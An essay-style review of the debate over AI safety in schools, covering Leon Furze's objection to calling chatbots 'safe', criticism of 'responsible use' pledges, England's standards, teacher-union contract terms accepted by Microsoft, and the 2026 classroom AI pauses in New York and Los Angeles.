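In *Alcohol Free AI*, the Australian consultant Leon Furze argues that schools should stop calling AI "safe". He criticizes the state of New South Wales for describing NSWEduChat, a chatbot it was testing in 16 schools, as a "safe and beneficial educational tool". He compares this to a teacher handing out alcohol-free beer so that 15-year-olds can learn to drink responsibly. Furze applauds the chatbot's safeguards but thinks the word "safe" gives schools false confidence, because language models are inherently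 prone to bias and to making things up.

His best argument is that an education department or small company usually builds its chatbot on someone else's model, and a change to that model can undo the safeguards. Harvey and colleagues' interviews support this. One software maker told them that it had to keep retesting its product in case OpenAI's changes had affected the answers. England's standards require companies to test new versions before release, but a company may not control when the underlying model changes.

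Furze is less convincing when he implies that only something free of risk deserves the word "safe", since he also asks when AI will be "safe enough". A school could use the word honestly if it also said which dangers it had tested for and how often the safeguards failed. Furze thinks a ban is impractical and instead wants schools to teach students about the risks, as they already do with cyberbullying. But this would not protect students from a program that someone else uses to grade or accuse them.

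The word "responsible" has critics too. The 2025 editorial *Critiquing AI in Education*, in the journal *Postdigital Science and Education*, complains that institutions respond to real concerns about learning and exploited workers with "confident commitments to 'responsible' use". Its examples include a $50 million partnership between OpenAI and leading universities, and UNESCO's framework of AI skills for students, which aims to produce "responsible users and co-creators". A promise to use AI responsibly does assume that people will use it, and the editorial says such projects commit schools to AI before anyone has discussed whether education needs it.

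But the editorial also warns that critics who blame only the technology let education "off the hook". AI may have spread so easily because schools already valued what was convenient and easy to automate. Ofqual's model fits this argument well, because the decision to put national grade totals ahead of individual students was not a technical one. One educator in the interviews made a similar point about cheating, asking whether a task that a computer can do is "the most meaningful task".

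The editorial also associates bans on classroom technology with a conservative vision of schooling, citing a campaigner's praise for a school's "classical intellect" and "Christian heritage". This is a weak argument against bans, since a parent can want chatbots kept out of a primary school without wanting a classical education.

Defenders of shared principles reply that these have to come first. The European Commission argues that putting legal and ethical principles at the centre of discussions about AI helps people design trustworthy and fair tools. The history of England's standards gives this some support. They began as "expectations" in 2025, gained detail after students gave their views, and by late 2026 formed the basis of a planned certification scheme. It would have been hard to certify products before anyone had written down what they should do. But principles do not always lead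 to enforcement, and students still could not enforce UNESCO's recommendation five years after it was made.

### Contracts and bans in late 2026

American schools had little national regulation to rely on, so some turned to contracts. In *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, Keierleber describes ten principles that the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, drew up and Microsoft accepted in September 2026. School districts can add them to their contracts with the company. Microsoft may not train AI models on students' or teachers' data or offer companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and it must report data breaches within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. Anthropic later accepted the same principles.

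On 2 December Microsoft added a plain-language guide for parents. The company said about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts were interested in the contract terms. Where a district adopts the terms, they are stronger than England's current standards because the school can enforce them itself.

Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, called the terms "a giant nothingburger" that did not deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being. Her campaign began after her son told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing books in his classroom. Her objection resembles what the teachers told Harvey and colleagues, yet a teachers' union wrote the terms. This may be because contracts suit some harms better than others. A court can decide whether a company reported a breach within 72 hours but would struggle to decide whether a chatbot had made a class worse at reading.

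Parents like Clancy had more success with a simpler demand, a moratorium on AI in New York City's classrooms. They began campaigning for it in 2025, and at the start of September 2026 the city suspended student-facing AI tools in elementary and middle schools for a year. Days later Los Angeles announced broad restrictions for students of all ages. Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier call by Williamson and other researchers to stop adopting educational products based on language models until policymakers understood the risks better.

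A pause prevents some harms while it lasts, but if it covers only student tools, staff programs such as cheating detectors and gun-detection cameras stay in place. A pause may also be hard to carry out. Los Angeles switched off the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. According to Keierleber, Google said that districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A school with an excellent policy can still have little choice if one company supplies most of its software.

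Ministers in England were also sounding more cautious. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported the views of Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education, on 17 November. His department's standards cover "personal tutors and chatbots", so his view is compatible with them only if he meant some chatbots rather than all.

The warnings of human extinction that September also reached schools. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, suggested that such headlines might lead schools to pause and review their technology more carefully. If so, fear of catastrophe would be drawing attention to everyday software rather than away from it. But those headlines cannot explain the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles, because both cities had announced them before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September.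 The parents behind New York's moratorium had been campaigning since the previous year over AI's effect on their children's lessons.
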